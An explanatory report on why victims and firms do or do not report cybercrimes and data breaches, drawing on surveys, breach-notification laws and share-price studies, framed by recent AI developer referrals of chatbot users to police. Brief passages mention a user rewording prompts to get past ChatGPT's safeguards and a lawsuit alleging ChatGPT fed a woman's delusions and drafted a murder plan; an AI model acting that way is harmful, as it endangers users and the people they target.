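# Mandatory cyber incident reporting, and whether AI developers would report misuse to the police

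## Who reports a cybercrime, and how missing reports are counted

Cyber incident reporting means telling an outside body, such as the police or a regulator, about a hack, an online fraud or another crime committed through computers. Much of it is voluntary. A company that criminals have locked out of its files, for example, can often choose between calling the police and dealing with the matter quietly. In other cases the company has a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell a named body about a defined event within a set time. Many victims never go to the police, and some organisations with a reporting duty don't report either. Researchers have measured fairly well how often victims choose not to report, but they are much less certain how often firms break a legal duty to do so.

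Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar choice. They can see what people type into their chatbots. A few of those people are planning crimes, and a developer that sees such a plan must decide whether to tell the police. Developers have been making that decision for only a short time, so the longer record of cyber incidents is worth searching for evidence of why firms do or don't report.

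OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported a user to law enforcement. According to *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (Teletica, 2026), a BBC article, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer spent almost two months sending ChatGPT messages about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack other people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime unit sent the case to the state police, who arrested the man three days later, on 19 June 2026. After 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic tag because the investigation had run late. As of mid-September he faced no charges, and his lawyer said he had been talking nonsense to a chatbot. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a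 user to the police, and a Florida woman now faces a second-degree felony charge.

### Victims, customers and the firm itself

Most of the evidence on cybercrime concerns victim reports, which come from the person or organisation attacked. When an attack shut down the University of the West of Scotland's online service for several days, the university handled it with the police, the Scottish government and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency. *Investigating what promotes and deters Scottish cybercrime reporting* (Sikra, Renaud and Thomas, 2024) includes this case and several others that appear below.

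OpenAI's message to the FBI was a customer report, which is a firm's account of what one of its own users has done or may do. The firm has usually suffered no harm itself. A self-report, by contrast, describes a failure of the firm's own systems or products. OpenAI made a mild one in public when it acknowledged, as Gizmodo reported, that its model's safety performance can degrade over long conversations.

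One message can be more than one of these. A hacked company that tells a regulator about stolen customer records is reporting as a victim, but it is also admitting that its defences failed. An AI developer that reports a chatbot conversation has a similar problem, because its own model wrote one side of it. Investigators in Brazil say the farmer researched poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. Only ChatGPT's replies would show whether the rewording worked, so a full transcript would be both a customer report and a self-report. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his queries without those replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). A defence lawyer has good reason to argue this, and it does not establish that OpenAI was shielding itself.

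Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a lawsuit in which lawyers allege that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him. A developer that refers such a user to the police also hands over the chatbot's replies, which are evidence about its own product and may later turn up in a civil case. The developer can avoid that for a while by closing the account without telling the police, but if the user then carries out the plan, it has to explain both the replies and its decision not to report them.

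### Who receives the report

The risk to a victim of reporting a cybercrime depends a good deal on who receives the report. Police investigate and may make arrests. A regulator supervises firms and can penalise them, so a hacked company that reports to one may be providing evidence against itself. Reporting to a national cyber agency is usually safer, because the agency mainly uses reports to help the victim recover and to warn other organisations about the same attackers.

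Some reports go first to a clearinghouse, which sorts them and passes them to the police. The best-known example is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, which takes reports of child abuse material through its CyberTipline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026. It also lists 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. A police referral is a developer's decision to send information about a user without being asked, so these requests, which came from the authorities, are not referrals.

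Firms also report to people who have no official role. Customers whose data was stolen can change their passwords and watch their bank accounts, and the target of a threat can get to safety. Investors, who do nothing to stop the crime, use the news to decide what the company is worth, which is one reason managers may prefer not to tell them.

### Where reports go missing

A report can go missing at any of five steps. Somebody has to notice the event, recognise it as something to report, pass it up to a person who can decide whether to report it, and send the report to one of these recipients, who then has to act on it.

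A cybercrime is hard to notice when the culprit works inside the organization. An employee of Dundee City Council moved more than a million pounds of the council's money into his own bank account, disguised as payments to fictitious suppliers. It is similarly hard for an AI developer to notice misuse when each of a user's questions looks innocent.

People who notice a problem may not know that it is worth reporting. In the earlier research that Sikra and colleagues reviewed, the lack of a common definition of a security incident discouraged reporting, and some Scottish victims thought the matter too trivial to mention. AI developers have to make a finer distinction, because much talk about violence is harmless. OpenAI notes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that people discuss violence with ChatGPT in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, and that it trains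 the model to recognise when a conversation moves towards a threat.

Incidents may also go unreported because employees hide them from their employer. At Sellafield, a British nuclear site, staff regularly covered up cyber incidents amid bullying and harassment, according to journalists cited by Sikra and colleagues. Employees elsewhere have had reason to fear being sued. A fraudster posing as an executive tricked an employee of Peebles Media Group into transferring about £200,000. The bank refunded £85,000, and the company sued the employee for the remaining £107,984. At OpenAI, the equivalent step is human review. According to Gizmodo, software flags conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and a person reads them. If that person finds an imminent threat, OpenAI can go to the police, but Gizmodo doesn't describe any obligation to do so.

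A report may go unsent even when everyone agrees that it is warranted. Scottish victims whose banks had refunded them often assumed that the bank would tell the police. A firm may also decide not to report. According to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, OpenAI banned an account before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada but decided not to alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for that decision.

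Finally, the recipient of a report may do nothing. One British woman who had lost retirement savings to an investment fraud gave a report to the City of London Police, but "nothing came of it". The Brazilian police acted quickly because they believed the father meant to kill the boy before 20 June, but the information had to be passed on three times before it reached them.

These cases come from court papers and a loose search of news stories, few of which explain how the victim reported the crime. They illustrate the steps but do not show how common each failure is. Even modest losses at each step compound. If four in five incidents passed each step, about 41% would reach the police after four steps (0.8⁴), and about 33% would lead to any action after a fifth (0.8⁵). The total does not show where the losses occurred, which matters for policy because a fine for failing to send a report does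 little about incidents that nobody noticed.

Some attacks are too disruptive to hide. Criminals who demanded £67 million from Royal Mail left 11,500 post office branches unable to handle international mail, and Sikra and colleagues infer that the scale of the harm itself promoted reporting. By contrast, when a user plans an attack with a chatbot, the developer may be the only other party that ever knows of it, unless the user acts on the plan or tells someone else.

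### Counting what nobody reported

The reporting rate is the share of all incidents that someone reported to a given body. The police can easily count the reports they receive, but the total number of incidents also includes those that victims kept quiet about or never noticed.

The reporting rate depends on what counts as an incident. Suppose a police force receives 100 reports in a year with 200 successful break-ins and 1,800 failed attempts. The reporting rate is 50% if only successful break-ins count, but 5% if failed attempts count too. The rate also depends on the mix of crimes. In a Scottish government survey, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 6.6% for stolen bank details to 1.8% for phone scams, so a year with more phone scams would lower the overall rate even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

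OpenAI has published the number of referrals it made to law enforcement, but no total from which to calculate a rate. It announced in October 2026 that it had made more than 200 between July and September. As Rijo points out, it gave no number of users or conversations, no earlier quarter for comparison and no count of arrests. Dividing the referrals by the conversations that software flagged, by the cases that reviewers found credible, or by the users who truly meant harm would give very different rates. OpenAI could work out the first two totals from its own records, but nobody knows how many users truly meant harm.

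Researchers usually estimate how many cybercrimes occur, reported or not, by surveying possible victims. They ask a sample of people or firms whether they suffered an attack and whether they told anyone. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains why the answers can mislead. It mainly criticizes estimates of money lost, where one person in a sample of 1,000 who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimated national total, but two of its points also apply to simple counts.

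Surveys can overstate how common attacks are, because victims may be more likely to respond than other firms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 firms were attacked, and half of the victims respond but only a tenth of the other firms do. Ten victims and 98 other firms reply, so about 9% of firms (10 out of 108) appear to have been attacked, when the true figure is 2%. A researcher who applied the 9% to all firms and compared the result with the number of attacks reported to the police would get a reporting rate more than four times too low. Asking each victim whether they reported the attack avoids that error but can overstate the reporting rate, since a firm that is comfortable telling a researcher about an attack is probably more likely to have told the police.

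Surveys are also unreliable for rare events, because some respondents always lie, exaggerate or misremember, and researchers seldom verify their answers. When real victims are rarer than unreliable respondents, false reports outnumber true ones, and a larger sample does not help.

Criminals' own records can reveal victims who didn't report the crime. The FBI spent seven months inside the operations of Hive, a gang that used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). This access allowed the FBI's director to estimate that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). But such records describe one gang, and a gang that investigators managed to penetrate may have had unusual victims.

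Researchers can also wait for breaches to come to light, for example when stolen data goes on sale or a journalist gets a tip, and then check whether the firm had told anyone. This method tends to overstate how often firms disclose breaches, because it misses concealed breaches that never come to light. The overstatement is largest for recent years, because concealed breaches from those years have had the least time to be discovered.

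Share prices provide indirect evidence of under-reporting by listed companies. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% when firms disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders exposed a withheld one. If managers chose at random what to disclose, the two falls should be similar, so the gap suggests that they withhold the worse news. But part of the gap may be investors punishing the concealment itself. The method also misses attacks that nobody ever discovers, because these do not affect share prices.

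None of these methods measures compliance with a reporting law, so a low rate of voluntary reporting isn't evidence that people broke one. The Scottish victims who didn't report a phone scam, for example, had no legal duty to call the police. Compliance has to be measured only among incidents that met the trigger, meaning the event or state of knowledge that starts a reporting duty. In the earlier example of 2,000 incidents and 100 reports, a duty might cover just 40 of the incidents. Compliance would then be 95% if firms reported 38 of those 40 and 10% if they reported 4, but the overall reporting rate would be 5% in both cases.

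## Attacked businesses that may call the police but need not

Most businesses that suffer a cyberattack do not call the police. *When do businesses report cybercrime?* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) lists surveys from the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in which roughly 8% to 15% of attacked businesses did. The Dutch survey, by van de Weijer, Leukfeldt and van der Zee, covered small and medium-sized firms.

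### How many firms call the police

Wanamaker's *Profile of Canadian Businesses who Report Cybercrime to Police* analyses Canada's first national survey on the subject, which Statistics Canada ran in early 2018. The survey covered businesses with at least ten employees, and 10,794 of them (86% of the sample) answered questions about the previous year. About 21% had experienced a cyber incident. Of those, 9.6% had told the police about at least one incident, and 6.3% about all of them.

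Among affected firms, 15.0% of those with 250 or more employees had reported at least one incident to the police, compared with 8.4% of those with fewer than 50. This gap may overstate how much readier large firms are to report a given incident, because a firm with more incidents has more chances to report at least one. If every firm had an independent 10% chance of reporting each incident, 10% of firms with one incident and 41% of firms with five would have reported at least one. The shares that reported every incident are closer, at 7.6% of the large firms and 6.3% of the small ones, but this comparison may understate large firms' readiness, because a firm with more incidents is less likely to report them all.

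The share of affected businesses that told the police has since risen slightly, from 10% in 2021 to 13% in 2023, according to Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024). Respondents counted only incidents that had affected the business, so blocked attacks do not lower the rate. Over the same two years, the share of businesses affected fell from 18% to 16% and the mix of attacks changed, so the rise may not mean that firms became more willing to call the police about the same kind of attack.

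According to The Canadian Press' *Fewer break-ins, more con jobs* (2026), scams and fraud hit 55% of affected businesses in 2025, up from 50% in 2023, while the share hit by ransomware fell from 13% to 8%. A firm that has lost money to a scam has an obvious reason to call a bank first. In one case, fraudsters joined an email conversation between an electrical contractor in Ontario and a longtime supplier, and the contractor's firm sent them five payments totalling C$36,070. The fraudsters' bank told the owner that it couldn't help because he wasn't a customer, and his own bank has so far denied his claim. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud, but this can only be a rough guess because the centre can't count unreported fraud.

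Kemp and colleagues pooled the 2018, 2019 and 2020 rounds of a British government telephone survey, which reached 4,433 businesses. Of these, 1,965 had noticed at least one breach or attack in the previous year. Interviewers asked them whether they had told anyone outside the organisation about their most disruptive incident. About 39.5% had, but only 8.0% had told a public authority, a category that included the police, regulators, the tax authority and Action Fraud, the UK's main service for reporting online fraud. Of the firms that told someone outside, 10.5% named the police, which is about 4% of all affected firms. The true share could be higher, because nearly a third of the firms that told someone didn't say whom. But firms are most likely to report their worst incident, so the rate for all incidents is probably lower.

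The latest British figures come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In interviews from August to December 2025, 43% of businesses said they had noticed a breach or attack, and 40% of those had told someone outside the business about the worst one. The survey's figure of 6% for reports to the police is a share of the 204 firms that told somebody other than an IT provider or a parent company. These firms make up at most 40% of the affected businesses, so no more than about 2.4% of affected businesses told the police directly. Adding Action Fraud (9% of the 204) and the National Crime Agency (2%) raises that maximum to about 7%. The 6% represents about a dozen firms, which is too few to show whether the rate has changed since 2020.

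The Canadian and British surveys measure reporting differently, so their results don't show that Canadian firms trust the police more. The Canadian survey leaves out businesses with fewer than ten employees and attacks that had no effect, and it counts a firm as reporting if it called the police about any incident in the year. The British survey includes the smallest employers and many failed attacks, and its question about reporting covers one incident per firm.

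### The victims in Hive's records

The FBI estimated that only about 20% of the Hive ransomware gang's victims had reported. It started from the gang's victims rather than from a survey. Surveys miss attacks that firms did not notice or would not disclose, as DSIT acknowledges of its own survey. A gang's records include these attacks because the gang has reason to track whom it is extorting.

Hive's victims had also all suffered the same serious crime, whereas 51% of affected businesses in the 2025 British survey had experienced only phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money). Only 44% of affected businesses had suffered anything that met the official definition of a cyber crime. A low overall reporting rate in such a survey mostly reflects what firms do about suspicious emails. Suppose 950 firms receive phishing emails and 2% of them tell the police,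 while 50 firms suffer ransomware and 20% of them do. The overall rate would be 2.9% (29 firms out of 1,000).

Any error in the Hive figure is more likely to come from the count of reports. Calculating the share requires matching the gang's victims with reports to the authorities, and a match is easy to miss if a victim reported to a police force abroad or under a parent company's name. Missed matches would make the reporting rate look too low. Even so, it is hard to explain all of the failure to report by saying the incidents were trivial, as one can with phishing emails, because criminals were holding these victims' files for ransom.

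### The reasons firms give

Statistics Canada asked firms why they hadn't gone to the police, and they could give several reasons. The answers for 2017, from Wanamaker's analysis, were:

| Reason for not telling the police | All firms | 10–49 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved the incident internally | 52.1% | 50.0% | 70.3% |
| Resolved it through an IT consultant | 32.5% | 33.5% | 18.0% |
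| Thought it too minor | 29.1% | 25.4% | 42.2% |
| Did not think of contacting the police | 23.5% | 24.6% | 15.0% |
| Thought the police would not consider it important | 18.8% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Did not want to spend more time or money on it | 14.2% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| Doubted that the culprit would get adequate punishment | 12.3% | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| Lacked evidence | 9.3% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Found the reporting process too complicated | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
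| Had found the police response unsatisfactory before | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

The top three reasons were the same in 2023, when 55% said they had resolved incidents internally, 35% called them too minor and 31% had relied on consultants or contractors.

British firms answered very differently in 2025. Among those that had told nobody outside the firm about their worst incident, 72% said it wasn't significant enough, and only 3% said they had dealt with it internally. Part of the difference comes from who was asked. Canadian firms that called a consultant but not the police had to give a reason, whereas British firms that called an outside IT provider did not get the question because they had already told someone outside. The two answers also overlap, since an office manager who deletes a phishing email has dealt with it internally, probably because it was trivial.

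The answer "resolved internally" does little to explain why a firm did not call the police. A shopkeeper who has replaced a broken window may still want the police to find the burglar. Firms that give this answer seem to regard the attack as a technical fault that is over once the computers work again.

Triviality is the best-supported reason for not calling the police, because the British cost figures are consistent with it. The median cost of a firm's most disruptive incident was £0, and 72% of firms said it took no time at all to get back to normal. Even at the 95th percentile, the cost was only £4,000. These are the firms' own estimates, and a survey of this size can easily miss rare, very expensive attacks, but they suggest that a typical affected firm had little to report to the police.

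Doubts about the police are a much less common reason for not reporting. In Canada, 18.8% expected the police to consider the incident unimportant and 12.3% doubted that the culprit would be punished adequately, while in Britain only 5% of the firms that told nobody said that reporting would make no difference. Few firms cite a bad experience, perhaps because few have ever reported a cybercrime. The experiences that Sikra and colleagues collected in Scotland were mixed. When the manager of a small firm reported a ransomware attack in 2015, his local station had no contact numbers for cybercrime and no one who knew about it. A manager at an educational institution praised a specialist cybercrime officer who checked on him regularly and told him about the police raid on the attacker's house the morning it happened.

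In the British answers, only 10% of firms gave not knowing where to report as a reason, but this may be an understatement, because a firm that never considered reporting wouldn't have found out whether it knew how. Nearly a quarter of the Canadian firms had never thought of contacting the police. Only 34% of British businesses have written guidance on whom to notify after an attack, and 32% have guidance on when to report one outside the organisation. One English charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice told DSIT's interviewers that it hadn't known it had to report this.

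### What makes a report more likely

Firms give their reasons after the fact, often through an IT manager who may not have made the decision. Researchers can avoid relying on these explanations by comparing the firms that reported with those that didn't. Kemp and colleagues did this with a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with reporting while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that a firm reports divided by the chance that it doesn't.

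The odds of telling a public authority were 2.8 times as high when an incident had some negative effect on the business as when it had none, and the odds of telling anyone outside the business were about 1.8 times as high. So serious incidents reach the authorities more often than trivial ones, but most still go unreported. If 5% of firms reported harmless incidents, for example, an odds ratio of 2.8 would imply that about 13% reported harmful ones. The Hive figure of 20% is also consistent with most serious incidents going unreported.

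Kemp and colleagues recorded harm only as present or absent, so a day of extra work for IT staff could count the same as a ruinous theft. They call for research on whether firms report more often as their financial losses grow. The two small Scottish firms that Sikra and colleagues interviewed fit that idea, though two firms can't establish it. One went to its local police in 2015 after losing access to its customer database. When the criminals returned the data, 95% of it was corrupted, leaving the firm with at most 400 of its roughly 4,500 contacts. It lost an estimated £20,000 of business. In 2022, ransomware locked the other firm's worksheets and administrative files but not its client files. It stayed open, left the matter to its IT specialist and never told the police.

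The type of attack mattered even more than harm. Compared with malware (malicious software such as viruses), the odds of telling an authority were about 18 times as high for hacking and 14 times as high for impersonation of the business. These estimates are very imprecise because so few firms reported anything, and the plausible range for hacking runs from about 7 to 59. The researchers put ransomware in the same category as ordinary viruses, so the ranking does not reflect seriousness. More likely, security software removes most viruses before anyone thinks of them as crimes, while money taken from the company's bank account looks like theft from the start.

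Outside advisers seem to affect who receives the report. Firms that outsourced their cybersecurity had about twice the odds of telling someone outside the firm, partly because the security provider itself counts as an outsider. Their odds of telling a public authority were not clearly higher than those of firms with no security arrangements. Firms with in-house security teams had about twice the odds of telling an authority, but the evidence is weak and the difference could be due to chance. Kemp and colleagues ask whether security companies discourage clients from involving the police, perhaps because they profit from handling incidents themselves. They cannot tell from their data, and a more innocent possible explanation is that clients see nothing left to report once the provider has fixed the problem.

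Insurance made no clear difference to reporting in the British data, which surprised Kemp and colleagues because earlier research, including a Canadian survey, had linked the two. They suggest that insurance may matter only when an attack causes a large loss that the firm can measure. In the 2025 survey, only about half of the British businesses with cyber insurance said they would tell their insurer about a breach, and many incidents presumably cost too little to claim for.

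Preparation is the other main predictor of reporting. In Wanamaker's analysis, firms that had told the police offered an average of 1.04 out of three possible kinds of formal cybersecurity training, against 0.50 for firms that hadn't. They also had more risk management measures, such as written policies and continuity plans. British firms that made cybersecurity a high priority were also more likely to tell an authority, at least in the 2018 and 2019 rounds. Training may help staff recognise a crime and know whom to call. But Wanamaker's regression did not control for how serious the incidents were, and firms with more to lose may both train their staff more and suffer attacks more worth reporting.

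### Is reputation the main cause?

The surveys give little support to the idea that fear of bad publicity is the main reason businesses don't report attacks, though researchers often cite it. In the 2025 British survey, the most common reason was that the incident was insignificant, followed by not knowing whom to tell (10%), doubting that reporting would make a difference (5%) and having dealt with the incident internally (3%). At most about 3% of firms could therefore have given reputation as their reason. Reputation is also absent from the ten reasons in Wanamaker's table, but this is weaker evidence because the table shows only how many firms chose each of those ten.

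Kemp and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report attacks that did harm, although fear for reputation should lead firms to hide their most damaging attacks. But serious harm is also harder to hide. This was true for Royal Mail and, in another case that Sikra and colleagues cite, for the Scottish car dealer Arnold Clark, after a ransomware gang leaked copies of customers' passports. Firms might still most want to conceal damaging attacks that nobody outside can see.

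Some results do fit the reputation theory. The odds of telling a public authority were about half as high for businesses in a group of sectors that included finance as for manufacturing, transport and construction firms. Kemp and colleagues suggest that financial firms may worry more about losing customers' trust. However, the result was only borderline in the full data and disappeared in the 2018 and 2019 rounds. In those two rounds, firms that held personal data electronically were less likely to tell anyone outside the business, but not when the researchers added the 2020 round.

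The surveys are also poor evidence of how common this fear is. A manager who wants to protect the firm's name has reason to give an interviewer a more respectable explanation, such as "too minor", or not to mention the attack at all. Only 3% of affected British businesses said in 2025 that an attack had damaged their reputation, but an attack that nobody hears about can't damage a reputation, so the figure would be low even if fear of publicity were common. Small firms also dominate the results. Businesses with 250 or more employees made up 0.6% of Kemp and colleagues' sample after it was weighted to match the British economy. In their share-price study, Amir, Levi and Livne looked at listed companies, which have far more public reputation to lose, and their results suggest that managers withhold the worst news.

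That study was about what companies tell investors, though, and a company can tell the police about an attack without announcing it. Fear of publicity would keep a firm from calling the police only if its managers expected the news to leak or the investigation to end in a public trial.

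## Data breach notification laws and the breaches nobody notified

A firm that loses its customers' personal data has less freedom to stay silent than one that loses only its own money. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003. Other states, the European Union and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, later imposed their own requirements. There is little evidence on how many firms comply, because a firm that hides a breach from its regulator usually hides it from researchers too.

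### What the laws require

The EU's duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The SEC adopted its current rule in 2023. Its guidance from 2011 and 2018 also covered material attacks (those that matter to investors) but set no fixed deadline.

| | US state laws | GDPR | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone obtains personal data without permission; most states excuse breaches unlikely to harm customers | The firm becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The company decides that a cyber incident is material |
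| Recipient | Affected customers; in many states also the attorney general or credit reporting agencies | The data protection regulator; also the people affected if the risk to them is high | Investors, through a public filing |
| Deadline | Usually "without unreasonable delay"; a few states set a number of days, often 30 or 45 | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for individuals | Four business days |
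| Penalty | Fines, which some states cap; some states also let customers sue | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | SEC enforcement, including civil fines |

The entries for the states are based on *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017), which compares the laws as they stood around 2015. At that time, 39 states excused a firm from notification if it judged harm to customers unlikely, 22 required notice to the attorney general, and only seven set a notification deadline in days. States have since amended many of these provisions.

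Under all three regimes, the firm itself judges whether the trigger has occurred. Australia has a similar duty, and its privacy regulator has described how firms used that discretion after ransomware attacks. *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem* reports that notifications fell by 16% over six months, partly because some victims decided there was a "lack of evidence" that anyone had accessed or copied data. A firm that keeps poor records of activity on its network will often lack such evidence even when attackers have taken data.

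When a firm gives no notice of a breach, it may have missed the breach, found it and lawfully decided that it didn't require notice, or hidden it illegally. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Half of the respondents to a 2019 survey by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, believed that firms underreport cybercrime even when the law requires a report. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show that half of notifiable incidents go unreported.

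### Breaches missing from the public record in the United States

Bisogni and colleagues used differences between state laws to estimate how many breaches never become public. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015, which the Identity Theft Resource Center had compiled from official notices and news reports, and compared the number per firm across states and sectors. They assumed that a hospital, for example, is equally likely to suffer a breach in any state. If a state with a weaker law has fewer known breaches per hospital than another state, the missing breaches presumably happened but never became public.

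States whose attorneys general published the notices they received had 43% more known breaches than states where firms did not have to notify the attorney general. Requiring firms to notify credit reporting agencies was associated with 34% more known breaches, and exempting breaches that firms judged unlikely to cause harm was associated with 21% fewer. From these estimates, Bisogni and colleagues calculated that 1,264 breaches, rather than 781, would have become public in 2015 if every state had adopted the two disclosure provisions and abolished the exemption.

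The researchers estimate that nearly three-quarters of the difference of 483 breaches comes from the disclosure provisions. Firms had already told their customers about those breaches, but the news had not reached the public list. The rest comes from an exemption that firms could lawfully use, so the difference is not a count of lawbreaking. Some of it may still reflect illegal concealment, because a firm that has to notify credit agencies as well as customers may be less willing to risk hiding a breach, but the method cannot show how much.

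The estimates also depend on where firms have their headquarters, because the list assigns each breach to the head office's state, while the legal duty depends on where the affected customers live. To check whether this mattered, the researchers reran the analysis without financial firms and without retail and other businesses, the sectors with the most companies operating in several states. The effect of the exemption disappeared, and the effect of publishing notices could no longer be distinguished from zero. Only the effect of notifying credit agencies remained, at about 24%. The paper describes the results as robust, but the figure of 483 looks less reliable than that.

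Other patterns in the data suggest which breaches stay hidden. In states where news reached the press mainly through customers, the median known breach was larger, at 2,929 or 6,000 records depending on whether the attorney general also received a private notice. The press probably missed small breaches there because few people got a letter. Retail and other businesses had the fewest known breaches per firm, about a twelfth of the rate in education. Their notices also mentioned hacking more often than expected and accidental disclosure much less often (29 cases, against an expected 51). Bisogni and colleagues suspect that these firms fail to detect many breaches.

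Even firms that did notify customers took a long time. Letters from four states in 2014 show that firms notified customers an average of 44 days after discovering a breach and 102 days after the breach itself. Bisogni and colleagues therefore doubted that European firms could meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. But the comparison is a little unfair, because a first notice to a regulator can be brief, whereas a firm can't write to its customers until it knows whose data it lost.

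Researchers at UNSW and the University of Melbourne analysed thousands of notifications to state attorneys general and found that the time between an attack and the firm's report lengthened significantly after 2017, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. Firms may be delaying their reports, or attackers may be getting better at staying hidden. In either case, a count of recent breaches will be too low until the late reports arrive.

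### Attacks that listed companies kept from investors

The share-price study *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) comes closer to measuring deliberate silence, because it identifies cases in which the company knew about the attack. It covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. In 47 cases, the company had known for at least two days and said nothing until an outsider exposed the attack. The companies treated the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial, sometimes by ignoring reports about them.

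Excluding attacks that were supposedly immaterial, companies withheld 47 of the 190 that came to light, or about a quarter. The real share is probably higher, because this count misses withheld attacks that never came to light. No court ruled on whether the 47 were material, so the figure is not a rate of illegal concealment.

Amir and colleagues also scored each attack's severity by the type of data, the number of records stolen and the source of the breach. Withheld attacks were more severe by this score too, so investors' anger at the concealment can't be the only reason share prices fell further after those attacks were exposed.

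They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see a 40% chance that one has occurred. The figure is sometimes easy to misread as the share of attacks that companies hide, so the reasoning is worth following. If investors suspect that a silent company is hiding an attack, they mark its shares down by the probability of an attack times the loss they would expect from it. A manager gains from disclosing only if the actual attack would lower the share price by less than that suspicion already has. The average fall after disclosure was 0.72%. If disclosed losses range evenly from zero up to the worst that managers will admit, that worst loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. The average fall after exposure was 3.56%, so the required level of suspicion is:

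1.44 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 40%

If investors were also punishing the concealment, 3.56% overstates the damage from the attack itself, and the true level of suspicion would be above 40%. Amir and colleagues note that outsiders discover few attacks, so investors rarely have reason to be very suspicious and managers can usually wait without much risk.

Companies that withheld news of attacks tended to have fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. They were also less likely to be in high-tech industries, where the risk of being sued is higher. Companies that explain their silence usually call the attack immaterial, but Amir and colleagues suspect the real reason is fear of the lawsuits that almost automatically follow disclosure.

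Clear rules seem to affect managers' behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares on private knowledge of an attack when state law plainly required them to report it. Where the duty depended more on their discretion, they were inclined to trade before the news came out. This is evidence about insider trading rather than reporting, but it suggests that a vague reporting duty gives managers time to profit before an attack becomes public.

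### Notification counts in Europe

European firms reported an average of 443 personal data breaches a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%, according to the law firm DLA Piper's analysis of regulators' figures, *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). But nobody knows how many breaches met the GDPR's threshold for notification, so the rise could reflect more attacks, better detection or greater willingness to report.

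Notification counts differ enough between countries to raise doubts about compliance, though they don't show how many breaches went unreported. The Dutch regulator received 20,881 notifications in 2018, and the Netherlands ranked first in Europe, ahead of Germany, which has almost five times as many people. A note from the IAPP (2019), an association of privacy professionals, gives two explanations. Dutch firms had already had a similar duty since January 2016, and many international companies are headquartered in the Netherlands, so some of the breaches may have happened abroad.

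The Dutch figures fit the idea that firms get used to reporting. Notifications to the regulator were already rising under the older law, from about 26 a day in early 2017 to 41 a day in the months before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They rose to 68 a day in the rest of that year.

Some of the Dutch notifications may have been unnecessary. The 2,300 from the first quarter of 2017 exceeded the 1,264 that Bisogni and colleagues estimated for the United States in all of 2015. They argue that a European firm has little to lose by telling a regulator that keeps the notice private, and may report doubtful cases to be safe. The GDPR also makes publicity less likely. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that firms must inform individuals only when a breach threatens their rights and freedoms. If a country has few notifications, many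 of its firms might be failing to report breaches, or fewer might be reporting doubtful cases.

Researchers can estimate the missing total by comparing separate lists of victims. Suppose the police know of 100 ransomware victims, a security company knows of 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The police list then includes a fifth of the victims on the company's list. If the lists are independent, the police probably know of about a fifth of all victims, which implies a total of about 500. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, known as capture-recapture, to attacks on Dutch businesses from 2019 to 2023, using police reports and two other sources. The lists may not be independent, however. If firms that hire a security company are also more likely to call the police, more victims will appear on both lists and the estimated total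 will be too low.

Researchers could measure compliance with notification laws by applying the same method to regulators' records, if they could work out which attacks required notification.

### Audits and honest ignorance

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models what would happen if a regulator inspected firms to check whether they were complying. The model has two identical firms with connected systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. If attackers still get in, the firm notices four times out of five and then decides whether to tell the regulator, which uses the report to help the other firm protect itself. The reporting firm doesn't benefit from this help and has to deal with the paperwork and any bad publicity, so neither firm reports without some threat of punishment.

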